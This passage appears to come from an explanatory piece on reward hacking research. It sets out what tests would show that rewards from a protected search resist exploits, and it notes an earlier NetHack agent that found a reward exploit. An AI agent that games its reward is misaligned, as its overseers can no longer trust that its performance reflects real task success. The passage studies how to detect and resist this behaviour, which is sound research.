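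The new exploits would need to break many of the comparison rewards, because otherwise surviving them would not be evidence of resistance. Agents trained on the protected rewards would also have to learn the task well when no exploit was present, since a reward that is always 0 can't be exploited but gives an agent nothing to learn from. The researchers would have to train more capable agents for longer than the search did, because the NetHack agent found its trick only once it could survive for thousands of turns. They would also have to score those agents on a measure the search never used.

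Even if a reward resisted all 20 of 20 new exploits, the true failure rate for exploits of that sort could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If rewards from the protected search resisted only the kinds of exploit included in that search, designers would have to extend their list of known exploits each time an agent found another.
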